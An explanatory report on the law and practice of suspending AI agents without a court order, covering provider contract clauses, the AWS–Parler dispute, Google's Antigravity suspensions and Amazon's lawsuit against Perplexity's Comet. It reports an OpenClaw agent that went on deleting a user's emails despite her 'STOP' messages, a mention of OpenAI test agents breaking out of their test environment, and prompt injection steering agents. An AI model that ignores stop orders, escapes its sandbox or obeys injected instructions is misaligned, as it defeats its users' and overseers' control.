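# When a provider may or must suspend an AI agent without a court order

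## What can be suspended, by whom, and on what grounds

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers, email and payments. The customer (the person or firm that deploys the agent) seldom owns everything the agent runs on. A model provider runs the AI model that the agent calls, and a host supplies the server that stores and runs the agent's program. The agent acts on platforms, which are online services such as shops, code repositories and email systems. Any of these firms can cut the agent off, ordinarily without a court's permission. A suspension is a cut-off that the firm can reverse, while a termination is permanent.

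Much of the law on suspension developed for accounts that held files, posts or web pages. Suspending an agent is more complicated because it is in the middle of doing something and its parts are spread across different companies.

### The parts of an agent

When the model at the centre of an agent is asked to send an email, it produces text requesting that one be sent. As Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, nothing happens until an ordinary program executes the request. That program holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the email account. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same division, with a coordinating wrapper, a model provider outside it, and independent software services as tools. The model returns text and tool instructions, and the wrapper decides whether to approve them.

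Telling an agent to stop may not work, as Summer Yue, a director at Meta, found in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an agent running on her own Mac mini, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted her screenshots, which show that she typed "Stop don't do anything" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone while the deletions continued. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that they ended only when she killed all the processes on the machine. Her messages had reached the model as more text to take into account, while killing the processes stopped the program that was deleting the emails.

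Yue could do that because the program ran on a machine in her house. Many agents run in the cloud. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program runs on a cloud company's machines, the model's provider keeps control of the model, each outside tool belongs to a separate firm, and the application's owner contributes the code and the sensitive data. These components are "rarely co-located or controlled by a single party". The customer assembles them; in the scheme of *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the deploying organisation selects the models and tools, sets the policies and provides the credentials.

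*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models, and most of the other agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Some companies supply more than one part of an agent. OpenAI, for instance, supplies both the model and the surrounding program of its ChatGPT Agent, but it has little control over the outside websites and services on which that agent acts.

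### An invoicing agent goes wrong

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to handle its invoices. The agent's program runs on a server rented from a host. It reads the sales ledger, calls a second firm's model to write invoices and reminders, and sends them through a third firm's email service. Then it starts demanding payment for goods that nobody ordered. The ledger may be corrupt, an outsider may have hidden an instruction in an incoming email, or the wholesaler may be committing fraud. The people who receive the demands cannot tell which, and the three suppliers cannot easily tell either. Each supplier knows an account and a billing address, but that is only the start of attribution, the work of establishing which agent, account and person are behind an action.

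The email firm has the most direct evidence. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes rules for its email service that give a fair idea of what such a firm looks at. According to the *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, AWS monitors outgoing mail, counts messages that bounce because the address does not exist, and collects complaints from recipients who press a "report spam" button. A bounce rate of 5% puts an account under review, and at 10% AWS may pause its sending. A complaint rate of 0.5% can also lead to a pause.

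These measures are meant to catch spammers and are poorly suited to the wholesaler's case. Its false demands go to real customers at working addresses, so few will bounce. One complaint per 200 messages would reach the complaint threshold, but recipients who believe the demand will pay rather than complain.

The model provider can see each demand before it goes out, since its model writes them, but each one looks like an invoice. If the ledger entry is false, the model provider has no accurate record to compare it with.

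The host can see that a machine is running, along with its network traffic and running costs. It may also be able to inspect the machine's memory. Bodea and colleagues assume that whoever controls the cloud infrastructure can do this unless the customer uses special hardware that protects the memory. Still, a server that sends false invoices behaves much like one that sends true ones. Only the wholesaler can check the invoices against its actual orders, and that doesn't help if the wholesaler is committing the fraud. The recipients know that they ordered nothing, but they have no contract with any of the suppliers.

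### Six places to halt it

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, identifies six places at which someone can halt a running agent.

| Place | Who typically controls it | What a halt does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends new output | The program may still carry out instructions it already has |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Customer | Cuts the program off from a tool | The program may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
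| The program's server | Customer or cloud operator | Ends the program | The model still serves everyone else, and someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Ends all answers from the model | The program runs on, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds access to chips | Export controls govern who acquires chips, so chips already in use keep working |
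| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Shuts down the local equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

Perez assigns the tool interfaces to the customer, who issues the credentials. The firm at the other end of the connection can also close it. If the email firm pauses the wholesaler's account, the demands immediately stop going out through that service, but little else changes. AWS's customers, for example, can still use its other services while their email is paused. The agent's program also keeps running, and it may switch to a second mail service if the wholesaler has connected one.

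A block by the model provider works more slowly, because demands already in the queue still go out even though the agent can't write new ones. The customer may also be able to get around the block by switching to another provider's model, since nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let users choose among model providers. Taking down the model's servers would be far more drastic, because every other customer would lose the model too.

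The host can shut down the agent's program, but this also shuts down whatever else the wholesaler keeps on that server. The wholesaler can restart the agent on another firm's machine if it has a copy. Cutting off processors or power is a poor way to stop a single agent. Cutting the power to a data centre over some false invoices would be grossly disproportionate, and it would damage logs that might show who was responsible.

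Customers can often stop an agent themselves. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. They found none for four that run autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automation tool n8n), though this may only mean that the developers had not described one publicly. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment altogether, so a wholesaler that stopped its stock-ordering agent would also lose its invoicing agent.

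Perez does not present the six places to intervene as a complete list. When a group of OpenAI's test agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they had been communicating through a shared software repository, which was another place to intervene. However long the list gets, no single halt stops the whole system, and the firms that control the different places have no standing arrangement for acting together.

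### Four grounds for acting

A firm may be able to halt an agent without being entitled to do so. When no court is involved, its legal ground for halting the agent is normally a contract, the risk of liability, a statutory duty, or an order from an official body.

The usual ground for suspension is contract. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, AWS "may suspend" access immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, could harm other customers' systems, or could expose AWS to liability. With a clause like this, the wholesaler's host would have to show that its judgement was reasonable given what it knew, but would not have to prove fraud.

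Liability risk can give a host a motive to suspend an agent, but it does not by itself give the host a right to do so against its own customer. For that, the host will usually rely on the contract. The rules on intermediary liability determine when a provider is legally responsible for what its customers do through its service, and a safe harbour frees the provider from that liability as long as it meets set conditions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the European Union's Digital Services Act, liability depends largely on what the provider knew and how it responded to notice. A letter from a defrauded recipient can therefore make it risky for the host to do nothing, because the host now knows about the alleged fraud.

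Few statutes impose a duty to suspend, and those that do tend to place it on someone other than the supplier. Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires those who deploy a "high-risk" system to suspend its use when they have reason to consider that it presents a risk. The Act covers agents: *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that an agent counts as an AI system because it contains at least a general-purpose model and usually has an interface as well. But an invoicing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class, and even if it fell inside, the duty would be the wholesaler's and not that of the agent's host, model provider or email firm. Vietnam's AI law goes further by requiring developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. California sets a 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence when the licensee has disabled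 the system's labelling of AI-made content, a trigger that has little to do with danger.

An official order comes from outside the relationship. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An official order that takes effect immediately, before any court has reviewed it, is an emergency order.

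### May suspend and must suspend

A provider may choose whether to suspend when its grounds are contract or liability risk, but it must suspend when a statutory duty or a binding order requires it. If the email firm is merely permitted to suspend the wholesaler and decides to wait, it has broken no duty to suspend, though it may have weakened its position on liability. If it is required to suspend, waiting is itself a breach. When a suspension turns out to be a mistake, a provider that used a contractual permission without good reason has to answer to its customer, whereas one that obeyed an order can usually cite the order as its justification.

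Contracts can also require suspension. Under the AWS Customer Agreement, a customer who learns that an end user has caused a violation must immediately suspend that user's access. If the wholesaler also sold its invoicing agent as a service to small shops, and one shop used it to cheat people, the wholesaler would have to cut that shop off once it found out. AWS, which is further up the chain and has less information, would be allowed to do so but not required to.

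Some statutory duties leave a firm much of the discretion it would have if the statute said "may", because the firm itself judges whether the duty has arisen. Perez observes that Article 26(5) leaves the deployer to decide whether it has reason to consider the system risky, and gives it no independent means of finding out.

### How suspension differs from takedown

Most of the established law on acting without a court order concerns takedown, which means removing a specific item of content, or access to it, usually after a notice. Under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, a person who appears in an intimate image published without consent can ask the platform to remove it without a court order, and the platform must do so within 48 hours. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. Its staff can decide by looking at the existing image.

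The email firm, by contrast, wants to prevent a demand the agent has not yet written, so it must base a suspension on a prediction that Tuesday's demands will probably be false because Monday's were. That prediction fails if the wholesaler corrected its ledger overnight. AWS's procedure for reviewing a pause is also concerned with future email. A customer who wants to resume sending has to explain what caused the problem, which changes it has already made, and how those changes prevent a recurrence. Arguing that one message was lawful would not meet those requirements.

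A suspension also interrupts lawful work. The invoicing agent sends true invoices as well as false ones, and a pause delays both, which leaves the wholesaler's honest customers waiting for paperwork and hurts the wholesaler's cash flow. Lawyers and engineers call such harm to people or tasks other than the target "collateral effects". Closing the email account causes less collateral harm than shutting down the server, but the agent can get around it more easily, so the provider has to weigh one against the other.

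A suspension also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. According to Perez, no halt at any of the six places can reverse messages sent, orders and payments placed, calendar and database entries made, or records changed. The false demands stay in people's inboxes, and the suspension doesn't refund anyone who paid. Stopping the agent partway through a task can also create new problems, for example if the server goes down after the agent has marked a genuine invoice as sent but before the email leaves. Someone then has to work through the unfinished tasks one at a time.

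Takedown has the opposite weakness when an agent produces the content, because it leaves the agent running. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of a company that sets an agent the goal of promoting its business and lets it decide what to write and post. A platform can remove an unlawful post within hours of a notice, but the agent runs on someone else's server and can publish another.

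## Suspension under contract: AWS and Parler in 2021, Google Antigravity in 2026

Most suspensions rest on a contract that the provider wrote and the customer accepted by clicking a button. The suspension clauses at AWS, Google Cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI are broadly similar, but they differ in how sure the provider has to be before it acts. Under these clauses, the customer can claim little if the provider is wrong.

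### What the four agreements allow

AWS last updated its Customer Agreement on 1 June 2026. Its grounds for suspension include security risk, exposure to liability, use that "could be fraudulent", material breach, unpaid bills and insolvency. AWS may suspend one service or all of them, but only if it reasonably determines that one of the grounds applies. An email counts as notice when AWS sends it, whether or not the customer reads it.

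Google Cloud's terms as of May 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension and Termination*, let Google suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer's use "poses a risk to the Services, Google, or any third party". Google may also suspend for breach, for six months of inactivity, where the law requires it, or "at the request of governmental entities". The contract therefore permits Google to suspend a customer when an official asks, even if that official has no power to compel it. AWS may similarly terminate an account to comply with government requests.

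Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend access if it "reasonably believes or determines" that its services are at risk or under attack, that the customer is breaking the law or Anthropic's usage policies, or that the law prohibits it from serving the customer. Anthropic may also suspend access when serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or when one of its own vendors cuts it off. The vendor ground means that customers can be suspended because of a dispute they had no part in.

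OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement allowed suspension on three grounds: a legal requirement, a violation of the agreement or of OpenAI's policies, and the need to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". A new version took effect in January 2026. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas lists the same first two grounds but describes the third more broadly, as necessity to prevent harm. On violations, the 2025 wording is stricter on the provider than AWS's or Anthropic's terms, and about as strict as Google Cloud's clause on breach. It let OpenAI suspend if the customer "violates" the agreement and did not mention reasonable belief, so read literally, it required an actual violation.

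| | Standard for acting | Notice | Time to fix the problem | Customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Reasonable determination | Immediate, by email or a posting on its site | None before suspension; usually 30 days after it before AWS may terminate for the same problem | 30 days to retrieve data after an ordinary termination, with no such promise after termination for cause |
| Google Cloud | Reasonable belief for risk; actual breach for violations | Email with instructions for appeal | Owner must fix a violation immediately | No access during suspension; marked for deletion after nine months |
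| Anthropic | Reasonable belief or determination | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | None before suspension; 30 days before termination for breach | Access ends on termination, with no stated retrieval period |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Actual violation, or necessity in an emergency | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless there is need to act without warning | None before suspension; 30 days before termination for breach | OpenAI normally deletes it within 30 days of termination |

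The 30-day periods delay only the permanent cut-off. A provider that wants to stop an agent immediately will use its power to suspend, and no customer in the table has a firm right to fix the problem first. Google Cloud comes closest to offering one because, according to its help pages, Google may impose a suspension if the owner has not fixed the violation.

Access to data can matter more for an agent than for a website, because the logs that show why the agent acted as it did may be on the suspended server. The customer would then have to explain the incident to the provider without the best evidence of what happened.

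A customer with enough bargaining power can get better terms. The US government's version of the agreement with OpenAI, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026, omits policy violations as a ground for suspension. OpenAI may suspend a federal agency only where the law requires it or in a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. It must also keep performing the contract during a dispute. The 2025 agreement gave ordinary business customers none of these protections.

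### The clauses and the invoicing agent

The wholesaler whose agent is demanding payment for goods that nobody ordered would have little defence if its host suspended it. AWS could do so if it reasonably decided that the use "could be fraudulent", and a few complaints from recipients, with copies of the demands, would probably be enough. Showing that an outsider had planted an instruction in an incoming email would not help the wholesaler, because AWS customers are responsible for activity under their accounts whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach caused it. On Google Cloud, the risk to recipients would justify a suspension under the "any third party" wording.

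The model provider has less clear grounds to suspend. If the wholesaler is committing fraud, Anthropic may suspend it for breaking the law. But if the ledger is simply corrupt, Anthropic's services are not under attack, and the wholesaler is not obviously breaking any law or usage policy. It just failed to check the invoices before they went out. Anthropic's terms do make customers responsible for checking the model's output, with human review where appropriate, but that duty is in section D.3, and the suspension clause refers only to sections D.1, D.2 and D.4. Anthropic could treat the lapse as a material breach and give 30 days' notice of termination, but that would be too late to stop demands going out this afternoon. In practice it could probably suspend anyway, since it can't tell a corrupt ledger from a fraudulent one and needs only a reasonable belief.

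Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the wholesaler would be in violation if it used the service in a way that broke the law or violated other people's rights. False demands for money might well do so. If they turned out not to, OpenAI could not justify suspending the wholesaler on the ground that it had good reason to suspect a violation, unless the episode also counted as a security emergency.

### AWS suspends Parler

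In January 2021, AWS used its contractual power to suspend an entire social network. Parler, which had presented itself as a lightly moderated alternative to Twitter, ran on AWS's servers. AWS had been sending it examples of posts that called for violence since mid-November 2020. On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS wrote to Parler that it had reported 98 such posts over several weeks and had lost confidence in Parler's ability to deal with them. AWS said it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day, and promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move elsewhere.

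Parler was already offline when it sued AWS on 11 January in the federal court in Seattle. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made AWS restore the service while the case went on. To get one, Parler had to show that it was likely to win, or at least that its claims raised serious questions, and that without the order it would suffer harm that money could not repair. It also had to show that fairness between the parties and the public interest favoured an order.

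In the contract dispute, Parler relied on a clause that gave a party in material breach 30 days to fix the breach before termination. AWS relied on one clause that let it suspend a customer immediately for breach and another that let it terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS alleged that Parler had breached its Acceptable Use Policy, which at the time prohibited content that was "abusive" or "otherwise objectionable", among much else.

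Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January. Parler had not denied that some of the posts violated the policy, and the agreement allowed AWS to act immediately on a breach, so the 30-day clause did not help Parler. The same breach allowed both suspension and termination, so it made little difference whether AWS had suspended Parler or in effect terminated it. Parler had also alleged that AWS conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor, but the judge called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". AWS said it did not host Twitter's feed and so had no Twitter posts to suspend.

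Parler told the court that it faced ruin, but it also conceded that money could compensate much of its loss, which weakened its argument on harm. The judge also rejected the idea that the public interest could require AWS to host violent content of this kind, particularly so soon after the Capitol attack. Parler's claims did not involve the First Amendment, which restrains government and not private companies.

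The judge only predicted whether Parler's claims were likely to succeed. She ruled in ten days, based on written statements and a short hearing, and said expressly that she was not dismissing the claims. Because Parler did not dispute the breach, she did not need to decide how many bad posts make a breach, or whether AWS had to choose something milder than shutting down the whole service. She also did not rule on AWS's argument that federal law protects a host that removes objectionable material in good faith.

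Parler got back online in mid-February with another host. In March it dropped the federal case and sued AWS in Washington state court, with claims including breach of contract and defamation. No court seems to have issued a reported judgment on whether AWS broke the contract.

AWS has since changed the wording that decided the case. In 2021 it could suspend a customer if it determined that the customer was "in breach". Now it must reasonably determine that the customer is in material breach. A right to suspend also now lets AWS terminate immediately only if the problem cannot be remedied or the customer has failed to remedy it within 30 days of the suspension. A customer in Parler's position in 2026 would therefore have a better argument against termination, but AWS could still take it offline overnight.

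### Should a host judge the whole service?

When AWS suspended Parler, millions of posts that had nothing to do with violence disappeared along with the rest. Within days, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected in *Beyond Platforms* (2021) that a host generally can't delete one post or ban one user, as a social network can, so it punishes everyone on the service for what some of them wrote. Those users have no contract with the host and may not know which company it is, so they have nobody to complain to. Because a few large firms provide much of the internet's infrastructure, a customer that loses one provider may also struggle to find another.

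Some people who hold this power share the worry. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer in 2017. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that the decision had been arbitrary and that nobody should have the power he had just used.

AWS replied that it had begun with individual posts, which it reported to Parler for weeks, and that Parler had left some of them up. It also said that Parler had a backlog of 26,000 reports and planned to rely on volunteers to clear it. On this view, AWS was judging whether Parler could keep posts encouraging violence off its service, and the 98 posts and the backlog were evidence that it couldn't. A host that had to wait for a court order would keep supplying the servers for such posts in the meantime. Parler's return within about five weeks also suggests that it could survive losing AWS, although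 five weeks is a long time for a social network to be offline.

The reply is persuasive in Parler's case because AWS had given weeks of warnings and Parler did not deny the breach. But AWS's contract did not require warnings or an undisputed breach, so a host with the same clause could have acted on the first complaint.

This reasoning applies fairly well to agents. If 20 of the wholesaler's 1,000 invoices are false, the 2% figure alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to cut the agent off. The host also needs to know whether the wholesaler can find the fault and stop it from recurring. If it can, pausing the invoicing for an afternoon may be enough. If the wholesaler ignores the reports, the case for closing the account becomes much stronger, even though 98% of the invoices are genuine. Suspension may be more urgent than it was with Parler, however, because an agent can send thousands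 of demands while its host waits for a reply to the first warning.

### Google Antigravity

In February 2026 Google began suspending users who had reached Antigravity, its coding agent, through other companies' software, including OpenClaw. These users had signed in to Antigravity and passed that login to the outside tool, which used it to call Google's models. VentureBeat reported that Google regarded this as malicious usage. It also saw the suspensions as part of a commercial pattern in which model providers were steering customers towards their own agents, where they could collect all of the usage data and subscription revenue.

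Google had a contractual basis for the suspensions. Antigravity's terms, in a copy that predates the December revision, prohibited using the service "in connection with products not provided by us". Google gave OpenClaw as an example and warned that a breach could lead to suspension or termination. The wording is very broad, since almost every programmer works with products that Google did not provide. The clause also did not require harm, so using OpenClaw was a breach even if the agent did its work flawlessly.

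On 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that this went further than an earlier suggestion by Varun Mohan, who leads work on Antigravity, that only "eligible" users would return. Google kept its ban on third-party tools, naming Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Users who wanted an outside agent were to connect it through a separate developer key. Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future.

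Later complaints on Google's developer forum suggest that those steps did not always work. In *Google AI Pro subscriber* (2026), a paying user reports filing an appeal on 20 May and having no answer about seven days later, though a response was due within 24 to 72 hours. In *Appeal Request*, another user, whom Google suspended on 23 June, denies ever using a third-party tool. Both reports are the users' own, and someone who had broken the rule would have reason to deny it. But both quote the same error message, which stated only that Google had disabled the service for a violation of its terms, and a user can do little to rebut an accusation without knowing what the alleged violation was.

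### The November mistake

On 28 November a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. Antigravity had blocked him from using its models until he completed an identity check, and Google disabled the account while he was trying to complete it. Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using a Gemini subscription.

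They had the wrong cause. According to *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026), Noah had left the account unused for some time and then activated a gifted trial on it, and Google's automated systems flagged the combination as a sign of fraud. Mohan confirmed this on 29 November. The next day Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI usage, and said the systems guard against hijacking and abuse. Noah accepted the explanation, but only Google has the records that would confirm it.

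The notice Noah received gave a different reason. According to Copes, Google's message treated the account as one of a group that someone, perhaps using a bot, had set up or run to get around its rules. An appeal based on that notice would have addressed the charge of multiple accounts, when the actual triggers were a long period of inactivity and a free trial. The reference to bots should also worry people who run agents. An agent working through its owner's account is automated, and a system that treats automation as a sign of abuse may have trouble telling a permitted agent from a hijacker.

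#### How far a ban reaches

Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, explains why this ban caused more alarm than the February suspensions. A developer who loses access to Claude or OpenAI's Codex loses a coding tool, but losing a Google account can mean losing email, photos, stored files and the ability to reset passwords for other services. In February, VentureBeat found posts on X and Y Combinator's chat boards from several users who said they had lost access to their Google accounts after running OpenClaw. The November episode is a reason to treat those claims with care, because many people blamed an AI tool for a ban that had another cause.

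A ban on a Google account can also stop agents. Google Cloud warns that the owner of a disabled account can't reach any of their cloud resources. If that person is a project's only owner, Google suspends the project and shuts down whatever is running on it. A wholesaler whose invoicing agent runs in a project owned only by one employee could therefore lose the agent because of how that employee's account was used elsewhere. Google advises giving every project a second owner. But a customer whom Google suspends from Google Cloud for repeated violations there keeps Gmail.

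A second complaint that weekend also described a restriction spreading from one Google service to others. The developer Ed Andersen said that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which led to his YouTube channel's suspension from the programme that pays creators. Andersen argued that Google should block only the service that has the problem.

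#### The appeal and the new terms

Noah had his account back within a day, but millions had seen his post and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind had publicly promised to help. Sharma observes that most people in his position have only the appeal form. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that more users would be able to unlock their accounts by text message, which should help when the only doubt is whether the right person is signing in.

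Google rewrote the Antigravity terms on 1 December. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that a user who violates the terms now loses access only to Antigravity. The user can appeal to get that access back. The new terms also permit much of what Google had punished in February. Other agents and interfaces may now run Antigravity if they run Google's unmodified program. Copes notes that Google still prohibits passing an Antigravity login to other software, using the service only as a channel to the models, and sharing accounts.

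This limits the collateral effects for users who break Antigravity's rules. It would not have helped Noah, who had not broken them. His ban came from the security systems that protect the whole Google account, and a false alarm there can still lock someone out of the entire account.

### What a wrongly suspended customer can claim

If a contract lets a provider suspend on a reasonable belief, a mistaken suspension does not breach it as long as the belief was reasonable at the time. The customer has to challenge the provider's grounds, and the provider holds most of the evidence about them. It is unsettled whether an automated alarm that no employee has checked can amount to a reasonable belief. Noah's case did not test this because Google gave way within a day. Under American contract law, a party with discretion must generally use it in good faith. That may help a customer against a provider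 that invents a pretext, but it is unlikely to help against an honest error.

A customer who proves a breach still faces limits on damages. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, lost customers, the value of the customer's content and the "unavailability" of its services, which is what a suspension causes. Any remaining damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months. If the wholesaler pays its host $300 a month, the most it could recover is $3,600, even if a week without invoices cost it ten times as much. A user on a free trial has paid nothing, so under a cap of this kind the limit is zero. AWS may also charge for the period of the suspension.

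Anthropic's terms go further and exclude all liability for the consequences of a "Service Suspension". But they define a Service Suspension as one made on the listed grounds, so a customer could argue that a suspension without any reasonable belief falls outside the definition. If that argument succeeded, the general limits would still exclude lost profits and cap liability at 12 months' fees.

For customers in the EU, AWS accepts that its liability limits don't cover its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In its terms for Japan, it acknowledges that courts there may refuse to apply the limits in such cases on grounds of public policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had the same exception for customers everywhere. An ordinary false alarm is neither gross negligence nor wilful misconduct, so the cap still applies to a customer who suffers one.

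Most customers would rather have the agent running again than receive compensation, but the contracts offer weak help here too. OpenAI promised to work with the customer to restore access once it had verified that the customer had "resolved the condition requiring suspension", and Anthropic's promise to resume service likewise depends on a cure. These promises are of little use to a customer who did nothing wrong, because there is nothing to resolve or cure. None of the four suspension clauses sets a deadline for deciding an appeal or provides for anyone outside the company to decide it.

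Outside review usually means arbitration, a private hearing whose result courts rarely overturn. Anthropic's terms first require 45 days of attempted settlement, though either side can seek an injunction in the meantime. Under AWS's American terms, an arbitrator can order AWS to restore a service. But the Parler ruling shows how hard it is to get such an order. Parler hurt its case by conceding that money could compensate for much of its loss, even though its agreement with AWS excluded lost profits from any damages. A customer in that position could argue that this limit makes damages inadequate, and the provider would answer that the customer had agreed to it.

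The people who depend on the agent have even less recourse. AWS's agreement gives no rights to third parties, except some whom its indemnity clause protects. If AWS wrongly suspends the wholesaler's server and a shop can't get a genuine invoice as a result, the shop has no contractual claim against AWS. It can complain only to the wholesaler, which may still be waiting for a reply to its own appeal.

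## A platform that shuts out its customers' agent: Amazon and Perplexity

A host or model provider that suspends an agent can rely on its contract with the customer. An online shop also has a contract with a customer who sends an agent to buy something, but it wants to keep that customer. It objects only to the agent, and it may have no agreement with the company that supplies it. Since November 2024 Amazon has been trying to keep the shopping agents of Perplexity, an AI search company, out of its store. It has used requests, a technical block and a federal lawsuit, but so far none of them has worked for long.

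### How Comet shops

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how they work, following the appeal court's description. When a shopper who is signed in to Amazon asks for a cheap pushchair, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On this account, Amazon's servers communicate only with the shopper's computer and never with Perplexity's servers, a detail that later decided the appeal.

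An earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In his letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025), Amazon's lawyer, says that Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop this and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. They never settled terms, and in August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet shopping through Amazon customers' own accounts.

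### From a block to a lawsuit

Amazon first complained to Perplexity's chief business officer, who replied that Comet was not "agentic", according to PPC Land's account of the complaint. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to block Comet from customer accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September, and on 31 October Kaba gave Perplexity until the following Monday afternoon to comply. Amazon sued in San Francisco on 4 November.

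Kaba's main charge was concealment. Comet identified itself to Amazon's servers as Google Chrome, although Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. This is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem, because Comet uses the same underlying code as Chrome, and other browsers built on that code also identify themselves as Chrome so that websites display properly. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the update that got past the barrier within a day.

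The letter also raised security concerns. Researchers had shown that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text hidden on a web page makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Perplexity said that shoppers' login details stay on their own devices. That doesn't fully answer the concern, since a signed-in agent can do damage without access to a password, and screenshots of account pages do leave the device.

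Lastly, Kaba complained that Comet might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. A shopper might reasonably think it was up to them whether to accept these drawbacks.

In its complaint, Amazon described Comet's conduct as trespass by "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity had already responded in a blog post, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), that large companies are bullies when they use legal threats to block innovation.

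### Whose permission counts

The complaint made claims under two computer-crime statutes, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's equivalent. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. For the CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026), a law professor who specialises in computer crime, asks roughly whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime if a shopper wants an agent's help and Amazon doesn't want the shopper to have it.

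Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a site that gathered people's social-network accounts in one place, and its users had allowed it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched addresses and carried on. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the letter. The judges reasoned that a bank could eject someone who brought a shotgun when coming to open a friend's safe deposit box, even if the friend had lent them the key.

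Comet's case looked much the same. Customers were willing to use the agent, but Amazon refused it access and blocked it, and Perplexity got round the block. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to grant a preliminary injunction, the kind of interim order that Parler had failed to get against AWS. Jones Day (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The order was due to take effect on 17 March but never came into force. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had paused it while Perplexity appealed.

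On appeal, Perplexity argued that its users were the ones visiting Amazon. According to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), it added in its reply brief that building a browser and automatically answering users' prompts did not amount to intentionally accessing Amazon's servers. Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warned that Amazon's reading of the law would also deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

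The Ninth Circuit agreed with Perplexity on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the CFAA applies to people (including companies) who access a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court had read "access" to mean entering a system or a part of one. The shopper's computer enters Amazon's system, while Perplexity only receives screenshots and sends instructions, so the panel concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses the system. The California claim failed too. That statute also covers someone who *causes* access, but the panel thought the shopper did that as well.

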